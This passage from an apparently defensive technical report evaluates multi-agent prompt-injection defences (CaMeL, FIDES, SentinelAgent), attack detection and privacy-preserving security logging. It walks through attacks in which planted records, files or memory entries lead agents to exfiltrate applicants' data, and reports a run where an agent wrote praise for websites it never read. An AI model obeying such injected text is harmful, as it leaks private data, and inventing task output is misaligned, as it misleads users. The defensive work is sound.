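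If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the 95% interval for GPT-4.1's extra loss under multi-CaMeL is about 3 to 29 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues call multi-CaMeL's extra loss modest and note that the confidence intervals for the two settings overlap for every model, but overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference.

Losses were larger on MultiAgentDojo, where individual CaMeL lowered scores by 23.5 points on average and multi-CaMeL lowered them by another 8.7. Fable 5's refusals reduced all three of its scores. On the 45 tasks where it didn't refuse, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version. Stronger models seem to lose less under the restrictions, though not consistently.

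The scores may also count some poorly done tasks as successes. In one MultiAgentDojo task, the user asks the system to give two people feedback based on their websites. Peters-Gill and colleagues publish a multi-CaMeL run that they describe as completing this task. The privileged model could not read the websites, so it wrote compliments about their design and content into the program before the web agent had fetched either page. Both people received praise that was not based on what their sites contained.

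### Tasks that depend on what an agent reads

Most failures on ordinary tasks happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An agent without CaMeL can read a result and then call another tool if it needs one. A CaMeL agent can do this only if its program already allows for it. If an employee asked the job-applicant system to do whatever each applicant requested in their cover note, the privileged model would have to guess the requests in advance.

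Fixed plans can also lead to wrong answers that look right. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and instead returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period. The parent's program had no step to check for this, so it used the wrong data. A developer can reduce this risk by having sub-agents return the machine and dates of the data as separate fields, which the program can compare with the request.

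### What an attacker can still influence

Under control-flow integrity, untrusted data can still determine which of the planned actions a system takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, if a program invites applicants with five years' experience to an interview and rejects the rest, an applicant can get an invitation by lying about their experience.

Untrusted data can still influence which actions in a prewritten plan are carried out, so the risk depends on how many actions the plan contains. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, one of which asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. With policies switched off, two attacks succeeded this way. Such a program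 satisfies control-flow integrity because the privileged model wrote it in advance, but it lets whoever wrote the file use any tool. A developer should therefore also limit which tools a program may contain for a given request.

An attacker can also change values inside a correct plan, as in the example of Bob's address. Preventing this requires data policies, but Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL without any because, they explain, their results would have depended on which policies they chose. In the rerun by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL blocked every attack with its policy checks on but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary task runs, about half as many as without them. The banking tasks often ask an agent to make a payment using details from a file, which a strict policy forbids, so policies might block fewer tasks in other systems. Even so, multi-CaMeL with useful policies would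 probably complete fewer tasks than the table suggests.

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's interpreter fails to track some dependencies. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if a customer's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, and the interpreter leaves the variable marked as public, although its value reveals something about the balance. If a later step sends an email only when "rich" is true, the policy check won't detect that the email leaks information about the balance.

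Multi-CaMeL extends the same interpreter, so it could overlook a similar dependency when it checks a message to a sub-agent. The proof assumes the interpreter enforces the message rule perfectly, which the current code may not do. An attacker who exploited this gap could probably only choose between sentences the privileged model had written, unless the program built its message piece by piece in a loop.

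Garby and colleagues found another leak in CaMeL, which reruns failed programs from outside the interpreter. Each blocked attempt can reveal a little about the private data that caused the block, so an attacker could collect a whole secret over many attempts. This leak doesn't affect multi-CaMeL as released because it doesn't rerun failed programs.

### Systems that are not trees

The guarantee covers only trees of agents, not agents that message one another as equals, read from a shared memory or take work from a common queue. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the method to extend to a sub-agent with several parents if the sub-agent starts each call with no memory of earlier ones. Otherwise, untrusted text from one parent's task could enter the instructions for another's. In the other arrangements, there may be no clear point at which to separate messages from variables. Agents that share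 a memory would have to treat everything in it as data, and no test has shown how well they would work under that restriction.

### Information-flow control and Microsoft's FIDES

CaMeL's tracking of sources and permitted readers is a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data and limits where the labelled data can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses labels more flexibly. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When FIDES combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read it.

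The planning model in FIDES chooses one step at a time instead of writing a whole program at the start. It can read the trusted parts of each tool result, while FIDES hides the untrusted parts in variables, so the agent can adapt to some of what it finds. If the next step depends on hidden text, the planning model can ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. For instance, it could ask whether any email requests a meeting and add a calendar entry only if the answer is yes. An attacker can still force a wrong answer but can't put an instruction in it.

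Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. However, they had marked as untrusted every data field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, and a company can't know in advance which fields an attacker will choose. Averaged over the four task groups, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. The version they tested left out the restricted answers, so there is no measurement of how well that feature works.

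FIDES protects a single agent, and connecting several would require labels to pass between them, as they do in multi-CaMeL. Labels also tend to spread. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this spread without any language models. An agent that handled sensitive data treated everything it did afterwards as sensitive, and so did any agent it passed the data to. The paper measured the share of tool calls affected, since a policy might block those calls.

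Layouts with a central orchestrator did worst, because data passing between two other agents also marked the orchestrator. With five working agents and tasks in which 4 of 20 tool calls were sensitive, the central layout affected about 5 percentage points more calls than direct connections did. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread, but no layout prevented it. CaMeL avoids some of this problem by labelling each value instead of the whole agent.

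*APPA* (2026) proposes another way to keep labels from spreading. An agent can start a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted data, and the copy can return only an answer in a fixed format. The original agent's labels don't change, so it can still take actions that the policy would otherwise block.

### Integration work

To add multi-CaMeL to an existing system, a developer has to replace every agent's usual loop of reading and acting with a privileged model, a quarantined model and the interpreter. The developer also has to change the interface to each sub-agent so that it accepts a message and variables separately. A sub-agent from an outside supplier that accepts only ordinary text can't provide the same guarantee, because its planning model would read everything it received.

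Every tool also needs a full return schema, which lists the fields in its output and the type of each one. An ordinary agent can look at a result and work out its structure, but the privileged model has to write code that handles the result before the result exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add schemas to all the tools in both benchmarks to get reasonable performance. For the job-applicant system, the schema for the database query would specify that it returns a list of records, the name of every field and what the tool returns when it finds nothing. The researchers describe adding schemas as a modest, one-time job, but in a company whose tools change, someone would have to keep them up to date, since a renamed field could break every program that uses it.

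Schemas are useful for sub-agents' replies too. In the runs that Peters-Gill and colleagues include in their paper, sub-agents often replied in prose, and the orchestrator's program made further model calls to extract what it needed. The programs also had to include steps for handling errors, such as a fallback request in case the first failed. The paper doesn't report how much time or how many tokens these extra calls and steps added.

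Someone also has to maintain the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even a restricted form of Python is hard to analyse for security, and recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and limits on loops. However, models would be less familiar with such a language than with Python. Garby and colleagues, who built their own agent in a new language, list this unfamiliarity as a disadvantage.

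If the company wants data policies, it also has to label its data sources and write the rules, much as it would for a policy gate. It should rerun its ordinary tasks whenever it changes the privileged model, because the choice of model can greatly affect how many tasks the system completes. On MultiAgentDojo, the same multi-CaMeL code completed 66.0% of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 24.7% with GPT-4.1.

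The quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper, since extracting a value is easier than writing a program. Willison points out that a company could run it on its own machines, so the provider of the privileged model would see the employee's request but not the data. Individual CaMeL would lose this privacy in the job-applicant system, because the notification agent's privileged model reads the summary, whereas multi-CaMeL keeps the applicants' details in the variables.

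## Logging agent activity and detecting injections

Even a well-defended system will sometimes carry out an attacker's request. The company then needs to find out what data left the system, how the instruction got in and whether a copy of it remains. This requires telemetry, the records a running system emits about its messages, tool calls and decisions. A detector can also search these records for attacks in progress, but so far the evidence for using them to investigate afterward is much stronger.

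### What to record

Someone investigating a multi-agent attack has to follow one request through several agents. Each message and tool call should therefore produce a record with these fields:

| Field | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Trace identifier | Joins all the records that came from one user's request |
| Step and parent step | Shows which message or call led to this one, even when agents work in parallel |
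| Time and user | Places the step in order and links it to a login |
| Sender and receiver | Shows which agents the hostile text could have reached |
| Tool and arguments | Shows what the agent tried to do, including the recipient of an email |
| Provenance of each argument | Shows which source supplied the recipient and which supplied the text |
| Policy decision | Shows whether the gate allowed the call, and under which rule |
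| Outcome | Separates an email that an agent tried to send from one that went out |

As with provenance, the software around the agents should write these records, not the agents. Help Net Security reports that the AWS and SANS guidance also calls for immutable storage, so that no one can alter a record later. Whether the company may keep the full text of messages is a separate privacy question.

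Developers who collect telemetry to monitor speed often keep only a random sample of traces. A company that kept one trace in ten would lose the records of about nine attacks in ten, so it should keep at least every trace in which an agent read private data or sent something out.

### A trace of the job-applicant attack

The following trace is a simplified illustration based on the plans that Peters-Gill and colleagues published for the attacked system. It assumes that the company is trying out the four-rule policy described earlier, with the gate in log-only mode, which records decisions without enforcing them. All seven steps have the same trace identifier.

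| Step (parent) | Sender and receiver | Action | Provenance | Policy decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee to orchestrator | Ask for a summary to go to Julie on Slack | Employee | None needed | Received |
| 2 (1) | Orchestrator to database agent | Ask for applicants' details | Employee | None needed | Received |
| 3 (2) | Database agent to database | Query the records | Employee | Allow, rule 1 | Records returned, including the planted one |
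| 4 (2) | Database agent to orchestrator | Return the records | Applicants | None needed | Received |
| 5 (1) | Orchestrator to notification agent | Ask for the summary to go to Julie | Employee and applicants | None needed | Received |
| 6 (5) | Notification agent to Slack | Post the summary to Julie | Recipient from employee, text from applicants | Allow, rule 2 | Posted |
| 7 (5) | Notification agent to email | Send the summary to an outside address | Recipient and text from applicants | Would block, rule 4 | Sent |

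Julie gets her summary at step 6, so a monitor that only checks whether the system completed her task would report success, even though the theft at step 7 also succeeds. Wang saw the same pattern in the canary study, which tracked injected instructions by a hidden code. An agent would send the report its user wanted, then send another to the attacker.

Steps 6 and 7 contain the same text from the same source, but the recipient came from the employee at step 6 and from an applicant's record at step 7. A log with one provenance label per message would not show this difference, so each argument needs its own label.

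### What OpenTelemetry standardises

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, so one company's software can read records from another's. Its basic record is the span, which covers one operation from start to finish. Each span has a trace identifier and, unless it is the first in the trace, the identifier of its parent span.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets standard names for agents' activities. In the job-applicant system, each agent's work would appear as an "invoke_agent" span, with fields for the agent's name, the conversation and any data source the agent used. A companion document, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, defines an "execute_tool" span with the tool's name and an identifier for the call.

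The defaults leave out much of what an investigator needs. Tool arguments and results are optional fields, and OpenTelemetry advises against recording messages unless the developer opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. With the default settings, the trace would show that the notification agent had used the email tool, but not the address. As of April 2026, neither document lists a field for a policy gate's decision or the provenance of a single argument. The data-source field identifies a database that an agent used, but not which argument came from it. Developers have to add the missing fields themselves, and another company's software may not be able to interpret them.

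The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry now keeps the generative AI conventions in a separate repository (*Moved*). Rubinlake, a consultancy, dates the move to June 2026 (*OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*), and TrueFoundry (2026), which sells AI infrastructure, found no official release in the new repository as of August 21.

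Renaming a log field can disable a detection rule without causing an error, because the rule stops finding matches. OpenTelemetry reduces this risk by asking existing logging libraries to keep their old format unless the developer chooses the new one. The developer should still replay a known attack trace after each upgrade to check that the alerts appear.

### Rules, call counts and communication graphs

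A fixed detection rule describes a suspicious pattern in a trace. For example, a rule could raise an alert whenever an agent reads applicants' records and any agent then emails an address that the employee didn't mention. A policy gate could block the same pattern, but a detector can also use rules that are too uncertain to justify stopping work. The gate's refusals make good alerts, because an attacker whose email fails may try another tool.

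Arthur's *Prompt Injection in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging an event for each detection at every handoff between agents. Staff could then use the alarms to follow a hostile instruction as it spreads from one agent to the next. Arthur sells monitoring software and gives no measurements for this method. Detection rules also miss any attack their writer didn't think of.

Counting tool calls requires less knowledge of the attack. If an employee asks for one Slack message, the system should send one message, so an additional email is suspicious. Wang found that GPT-4o-mini made an average of 1.26 report-sending calls in compromised runs and 0.57 in clean ones, but doesn't report how many individual runs a threshold would have classified correctly. Counting also misses attacks that change the recipient of a legitimate message without adding another, and the expected count is hard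 to set for open-ended tasks.

A communication graph has a point for each agent and an arrow for each permitted flow of messages. A detector compares the actual traffic with the graph. Paul and Nandy report that this method caught 84% of cascading attacks. They give a false positive rate of 2.3% for their sanitiser's classifier but do not report one for the graph detector, so the study does not show how often the detector would interrupt harmless work.

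To catch the job-applicant attack, the developer would need to add tools and destinations to the graph, so that the email creates a new arrow from the notification agent to an outside address.

### How researchers tested SentinelAgent

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, describe a detector that combines a graph with models that read the messages. It starts with a map of which agents and tools can interact, taken from the system's configuration. As the system runs, it collects OpenTelemetry traces, adds each message and tool call to the map, and makes three kinds of check:

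- **Nodes:** a model checks each agent's output for signs of manipulation and faulty tool calls.
- **Edges:** another model checks the messages between agents for injections.
- **Paths:** code compares the sequence of steps with a library of attack paths, which a model drafts and security experts correct.

If a path looks suspicious, SentinelAgent repeats the node and edge checks with a stricter threshold. If the stricter checks find nothing, it refers the path to a person. It doesn't treat every unfamiliar path as an attack, because that would cause too many false alarms.

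The researchers tested SentinelAgent in two case studies. One used an email assistant whose three agents sort incoming mail, summarise important messages and answer routine ones. The researchers produced traces of normal runs and of runs under two attacks, and report that SentinelAgent detected both attacks. In one attack, the assistant forwarded a hostile email to another address. In the other, it told a stranger about an appointment in the user's calendar.

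The other case study used Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose multi-agent system. Text planted in a file led the orchestrator to have code run, and that code uploaded a private file to an outside server. The printed log shows a "yes" under the user's name before the code ran, so asking for confirmation did not prevent the upload.

He and colleagues report no detection rate or false positive rate for either system. A few successful detections show that the method can work, but not how many attacks it would miss or how many harmless tasks it would flag. The email study also gives little support for the path check. The researchers say one sign of both attacks was that the email went straight from the sorting agent to the replying agent, but they also list that route as normal for mail that needs an automatic reply. The useful evidence must therefore have come from the models that read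 the messages and tool calls, and they acknowledge that hostile text can mislead such models.

### Detection results from the canary study

Wang measured whether an agent's behaviour gives an attack away before it does harm. One signal was drift, the difference between the words in an agent's current step and those in its task description. The measure gives more weight to distinctive words. A value of 0 means that the two texts use words in the same proportions, and 1 means that they have none in common. Wang reports these values for GPT-4o-mini, with the hostile instruction already in its memory:

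| Step | Clean run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| Read the memory | 0.563 | 0.571 |
| Send the legitimate report | 0.714 | 0.747 |
| Send the report to the attacker | No such step | 0.868 |

Clean and attacked runs look almost the same until the harmful step, when the data is already leaving. Drift also rises during normal work, which makes a threshold hard to choose. In the test closest to the job-applicant system, where one agent passed a summary to another, drift at the last step was only 0.052 higher in attacked runs than in clean ones.

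Wang then trained a classifier on 21 features of each run, including drift, and reported its performance as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen attacked run higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The classifier's AUC was 0.853 when the training and test runs came from the same scenarios. Wang warns that this figure is inflated because the classifier could partly recognise which model had produced a run, and attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others. On scenarios the classifier hadn't seen in training, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.57. At 0.39, the classifier usually ranked a clean run as more suspicious than an attacked one.

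The higher figure is also hard to trust because the classifier's most important feature was the average drift after the hidden code entered the agent's context. Real attackers don't label their instructions with a code, so a defender wouldn't know where to start the average.

The time available to react was also short. GPT-4o-mini took the harmful action a median of one step after reading the injection, and never more than two. DeepSeek usually took two or three steps, but in some runs it finished the legitimate task first and acted up to 12 steps later. A monitor that only runs alongside the agents may therefore raise its alarm after the email has been sent, whereas a policy gate holds the call until its check is complete.

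Tracing an attack backwards worked much better. For each outgoing message, Wang searched earlier tool results and memory for the message's words of at least four characters. A source counted as a match if it shared at least three words with the message or accounted for at least 20% of it. This method found the correct path in all 22 compromised runs and never identified a wrong source.

With 22 runs, the 95% interval extends down to about 85%. It is also unclear how Wang chose these runs, because the paper describes them as all the compromised text runs, but its results by scenario contain 49 such runs without a defence. The injections were in plain wording, and an attacker who got the agent to translate or encode the stolen data would leave fewer words to match. In a database where hundreds of applicants use similar phrases, three shared words could point to the wrong record. Labels that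 the software attaches as data moves between agents would be more reliable, but word matching can help when those labels are missing.

Word matching works for forensics because the investigator already knows which message was harmful. Word matching alone wouldn't have identified the theft in Wang's test, since the legitimate report and the stolen one came from the same memory record. A detector has to pick out the harmful message from all the harmless ones, which is much harder when attacks are rare.

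### Why most alerts would be false

In a hypothetical company, agents exchange 150,000 messages a day, 15 of which contain injections. The company's detector catches 80% of the injections and has a false positive rate of 2.3%, the rate Paul and Nandy report for their sanitiser's classifier. The other numbers are invented.

The detector finds 0.80 × 15 = 12 injections. It also flags 0.023 × 149,985 ≈ 3,450 harmless messages. Staff therefore receive about 3,460 alerts a day, and about one in 290 is real. Checking them all at two minutes each would take 115 hours, a full day's work for more than 14 people.

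The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 3,450 | 0.3% |
| The detector catches every injection | 15 | 3,450 | 0.4% |
| The false positive rate falls to 0.1% | 12 | 150 | 7% |
| The false positive rate falls to 0.01% | 12 | 15 | 44% |
| There are 150 injections a day | 120 | 3,447 | 3% |
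| The detector checks only 3,000 messages, which include all 15 injections | 12 | 69 | 15% |

The share of true alerts depends heavily on the number of false alarms and barely on how many attacks the detector catches. The change in the last row is often the most practical improvement. In the job-applicant system, the company could check only emails that contain applicants' data and ignore routine messages between agents.

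A company could also require two detectors to agree. If their errors were independent, this would cut the false positive rate from 2.3% to about 0.05%. But models tend to make the same mistakes, so combining a model's alert with a different kind of evidence, such as an unexpected recipient, is more useful.

Grouping alerts by task doesn't solve the problem. At 15 messages per task, the company would run 10,000 tasks a day. If false alarms were independent, 29% of tasks (1 − 0.977¹⁵) would contain at least one.

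### Responding to an incident

The AWS and SANS guidance, as Help Net Security reports it, recommends starting containment on four layers at once: revoking credentials and suspending sessions; blocking outgoing traffic; disabling tools and freezing the agents' state; and restricting access to data while increasing logging. It also recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent automatically when it crosses a threshold. With the detector in the example above, a circuit breaker that reacted to any alert would stop almost three tasks in ten, so it should react only to precise rules, such as one that detects an attempt to email applicants' data to an unknown address.

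In the job-applicant system, a full response could proceed as follows:

1. Suspend the notification agent, revoke its email credentials and block outgoing email from the other agents. Cancel any tasks already in the queue.
2. Save a copy of the trace, the agents' memory and the planted record before anyone changes them.
3. Follow the trace back from the email to the planted record. Search for other requests that read the record, since the same instruction may have worked more than once.
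4. Remove the record from the agents' reach. Delete every summary, memory entry and cached result that came from it.
5. Work out whose details the email contained, and involve the people responsible for notifying them.
6. Change the rule or design that allowed the attack, replay it in a test system and then restore the agents' access.

Step 4 matters because restarting an agent doesn't clean its stored memory. In the canary study, GPT-4o-mini obeyed a hostile instruction left in memory in all 12 runs. The provenance records let staff find the affected entries. Without them, the company may have to erase everything the agents stored after they first read the malicious record.

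Staff can revoke credentials quickly only if they know which ones exist. AWS (2026), in slides on incident response, warns that AI systems create service accounts, keys and access tokens that never appear in the inventories responders use during an incident. Responders then can't tell what a stolen credential gives access to or how to cancel it. They also need to know which business functions will stop if they cancel it. For example, the notification agent may share its email account with a service that sends interview invitations.

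### Instrumentation, baselines and staffing

Some agent frameworks emit OpenTelemetry spans automatically, but developers have to add spans for tools the framework doesn't cover. Agents must also pass the trace identifier with each message, including through queues and outside suppliers, or the trace will break into pieces. Documentation from Honeycomb, which sells software for viewing traces, requires a conversation identifier on every span and calls for a unique name for each agent in a workflow. Recording policy decisions and provenance takes more work because the gate and the code that moves data between agents have to supply them.

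Counts and graphs need a baseline, which is a record of normal activity. The AWS and SANS guidance is to start with the highest-risk agents and collect at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules. The agents will run without tuned detection during that period, so the company should have a policy gate in place first. If employees request applicant summaries only twice a week, 30 days will yield about nine examples, too few to set a reliable threshold. An attack during the baseline period could also be recorded as normal activity, and a new model or prompt may change the agents' behaviour enough to require another baseline.

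A graph detector like SentinelAgent also needs security experts to review its attack paths at the start and check its mistakes regularly. Someone has to investigate the alerts, and at least one person with the authority to suspend an agent must be on call whenever the company's agents are running. The number of people needed depends mainly on the false positive rate, so a company should run a detector on its own traffic for a few days before deciding how many messages to check.

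## Protecting users' privacy in security logs

Someone investigating an attack wants the full text of every message to find the injected instruction. But attackers hide instructions in the emails, documents and personal records that people most want to keep private. A company that logs all this text creates another copy that attackers could steal.

Using several agents increases the privacy risk of logging because each handoff creates another copy of the data. In the seven-step trace of the job-applicant attack, the applicants' details appear at five steps: the query result, the database agent's reply, the orchestrator's instruction, the Slack post and the email. A full-text log would hold all five copies, in whole or in summary, so anyone who could open it could read about the applicants without having access to the database.

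### Evidence of leakage between agents

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measures how much private information agents share unnecessarily. It uses 1,000 scenarios set in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contains 29 private fields, and the task needs three of them. A run counts as a leak if a field the task doesn't need appears in a message, in shared memory or in the final answer.

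Of the multi-agent runs, 68.8% leaked private data in messages between agents, 46.7% in shared memory and 27.2% in the final answer. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent, then gave the user an appointment confirmation that leaked no private data.

A company that checks only final answers would miss 61% of the runs with a leak, since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere but only 27.2% leaked in the answer. The paper reports that such a check misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the difference between those two rates in percentage points.

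The rates are probably a poor guide to ordinary work with current models. Half the scenarios included an attack, most of the data was synthetic, and the models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The definition of a leak is also inconsistent. One passage allows agents to send one another the fields a task needs, but a table of definitions treats every private field in an internal message as unauthorised. If the researchers applied the stricter rule, the 68.8% includes messages the agents had to send.

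A leak in this study also doesn't mean that an outsider saw the data. El Yagoubi and colleagues list logs as another channel for leaks, but their large-scale results don't cover logs. The study still matters for logging because a full-text log copies whatever the agents send.

The simplest protection is therefore to send less data. If Julie needs only names and qualifications, the database agent shouldn't return home addresses. In a system like multi-CaMeL, which passes private values as named variables, the log can record a variable's name and provenance without its contents.

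### What each log design shows and exposes

| Design | What an investigator can see | What it exposes or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Which agent called which tool, when, and what the gate decided | The wording of the attack is lost, and the log still shows who asked about whom |
| Redacted text | Messages without names, addresses and numbers | The attacker's address is lost, and some private facts remain |
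| Keyed hashes | Whether the same value appears in two places | Anyone with the key can test guesses, and reworded text doesn't match |
| Encrypted text, opened after an alert | Everything in the traces that raised an alert | Whoever controls the key can read the rest |
| Full text, kept briefly | Everything, for a few days | Everything is exposed for those days, and an attack found later leaves no text |
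| Processing on the customer's systems | The customer can see everything, while the model provider sees only alerts | The customer's own staff may be able to read the text |
| Aggregate analysis | Patterns across many conversations | Single attacks disappear, and summaries may still reveal private facts |

Metadata can give investigators much of what they need if it includes provenance. In the job-applicant attack, the log could record that the email's recipient came from one numbered applicant record. Investigators could then read that record in the database, so the log wouldn't need a copy. This fails if someone has since edited or deleted the record, so the database should keep old versions for as long as an investigation might need them.

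For the encrypted design, the logging software can use public-key encryption, which lets it encrypt text that it can't decrypt. A separate service holds the private key and decrypts a trace only after an alert and a person's approval. An attacker who breaks into the log server gets only unreadable text. If the service uses a new key each day, the company can erase a day's text, including any backups, by deleting that day's key. Detectors have to check messages before the software encrypts them.

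*Clio* (2024) presents Anthropic's system for studying millions of conversations in aggregate without people reading them. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a model first describes each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system then groups similar descriptions and removes small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. Finally, a model grades each group's summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5.

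A company could use this method to notice that many applicants had started hiding similar instructions in their CVs. It would not find the single planted record in the job-applicant attack, because the minimum group size exists to hide single cases. Even at 15 similar injections a day, a group would take four days to reach the minimum of 50. *CLIOPATRA* studies how to extract private information from Clio's summaries, so a company should restrict access to the summaries too.

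### How redaction can remove the evidence

A typical redaction tool replaces every email address with the same label. In the log of the job-applicant attack, Julie's address and the attacker's would then look identical. Investigators couldn't tell where the applicants' details went, search for other emails to the attacker's address or ask its provider to close the account. If the tool also removed names, the company couldn't tell from the log whose details the email contained.

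Redaction also misses a lot of private information. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared ways of finding leaked data in 1,000 labelled pieces of text. Searching for known markers and standard formats, such as social security numbers, found 18% of the leaks. Adding a language model raised this to 93.4%, because most leaks were paraphrases. For example, a search for diagnosis codes would miss a sentence saying someone is having chemotherapy. Pattern-based redaction would probably work better on raw records than on agents' paraphrases, but a log of agents' messages contains both.

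A language model can redact paraphrases, but hostile text can mislead it, just as it can mislead a sanitising model. Once the original is deleted, nobody can check what the model removed.

Redaction is more useful if the software replaces each distinct value with its own code. Investigators could then see that the email went to a different address from the Slack message, and that the email's destination also appeared in an applicant's record. The software must create codes that an outsider can't decode.

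### Why plain hashes can be guessed

A hash function turns a value into a code of fixed length. The same value always gives the same code, and there is no practical way to calculate the value from the code alone. However, someone who steals a log of hashed values can hash every likely value and look for matches. US social security numbers have nine digits, so there are at most a billion of them. A single modern graphics card can compute more than a billion hashes a second, so an attacker could test them all within a second. Work email addresses are also easy to guess, because they usually follow a standard format and employees' names are often public.

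A keyed hash, such as HMAC, mixes a secret key into the calculation, so an attacker without the key can't test guesses. Anyone who has both the log and the key can test them as easily as with an ordinary hash, so the company should keep the key in a separate service that performs the matching.

Keyed hashes have two other limits. They still show repetition, so a colleague might recognise a person from a hash that appears every Monday morning. They also match only identical values. The software should convert addresses to a standard form before hashing them, because a capital letter would otherwise change the hash. The hash of a cover note will never match the hash of its summary, so keyed hashes suit addresses, links and record numbers much better than prose.

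### How false alerts determine what the company keeps

Deleting ordinary messages quickly and keeping the ones a detector flags can still leave many harmless messages in the logs. The number kept is the number of harmless messages per day, multiplied by the false positive rate and by the number of days flagged messages are kept. The hypothetical detector from the previous section raises about 3,450 false alerts a day, so keeping flagged messages for 90 days would mean holding about 310,000 harmless messages and 1,080 real injections.

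Investigators usually need the rest of the task as well as the flagged message. This multiplies the problem, because one false alert then preserves every message in the task. The figures below assume 15 messages per task and independent errors:

| What an alert preserves | False positive rate | Harmless messages held after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| The flagged message | 2.3% | 310,000 |
| The flagged message | 0.1% | 13,500 |
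| The whole task | 2.3% | 4 million |
| The whole task | 0.1% | 200,000 |

In the third row, the company keeps 29% of all its messages, so its logging is barely selective. Staff could check each alert and delete the harmless text early, but this would take an estimated 115 hours of work a day (see the previous section).

It is better to let the noisy detector raise alerts without extending log retention, and to extend retention only when a precise rule matches, such as one that detects attempts to send applicants' data to an unknown address. This also makes the detector harder to misuse. If its alerts extended retention, an applicant could fill a CV with suspicious phrases and cause the company to keep other applicants' details that an agent read in the same task.

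### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any log that contains information about an identifiable person. Replacing names with keyed hashes doesn't change this while the company holds the key. Several of its duties affect the design of a log:

- **Purpose limitation (Article 5):** the company must specify why it collects the data and can't reuse it for an incompatible purpose. A log kept for investigating attacks shouldn't become a record of how hard employees work.
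- **Data minimisation and storage limitation (Article 5):** the company may collect only what the purpose requires, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary.
- **Security (Article 32):** protection must suit the risk. The article gives encryption and pseudonymisation, which includes keyed hashing, as examples.
- **Impact assessment (Article 35):** the company must assess the risks beforehand if the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Logging employees' prompts together with applicants' records could well qualify.

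The GDPR also gives reasons to keep some logs. Recital 49 recognises processing personal data for network security as a legitimate interest, provided the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. When a company reports a data breach to the regulator, it must say, where possible, roughly how many people are affected. Without logs, it might have to assume that the attacker took every record.

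The EU's AI Act adds logging duties for high-risk systems. *Article 12* of the text adopted in 2024 (European Commission) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires companies that use the systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets the same minimum for companies that supply the systems.

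These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, citing delays in preparing technical standards. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. The trade body Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The 2024 text set these dates at 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

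The Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. A system that ranks applicants would almost certainly count. One that only summarises their details might be exempt as preparatory work, unless it profiles people.

The six-month minimum and the GDPR's limit on storage mostly concern different data, so they conflict less than they seem to. datenschutz notizen, a data-protection blog, calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. Article 12 requires logs of the events that make a system traceable, and for a recruitment system it doesn't expressly require the full text of messages. But Article 26 covers the logs a system automatically generates, so if those include full text, the six-month minimum might apply to the text as well. A company that plans to delete text sooner should get legal advice and check the amended Act.

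### A tiered log for the job-applicant system

The company can give each kind of data its own retention period and readers. The periods here are suggestions, apart from the six months, which follows the AI Act:

| Tier | Fields | Retention | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event record | Trace identifier, step and parent step, time, user's staff number, sender and receiver, tool, gate decision and rule, outcome, record numbers behind each argument, and whether the recipient is a colleague or an outsider | Six months | Security staff on duty |
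| Match codes | Keyed hashes of recipients' addresses, their domains and any links | 90 days | Investigators submit a value to the matching service and never see the key |
| Locked text | Encrypted messages, tool arguments and results, for tasks that read applicants' records or sent something out | Seven days | Nobody by default; one security manager and one privacy officer must both approve each opening |
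| Incident file | Text from a confirmed attack, with the planted record | Until the case closes, with a review every 90 days | Named investigators and legal staff |

Managers and recruiters can't read any tier. Whenever someone runs a search or opens locked text, the system records it in a separate log that investigators can't change.

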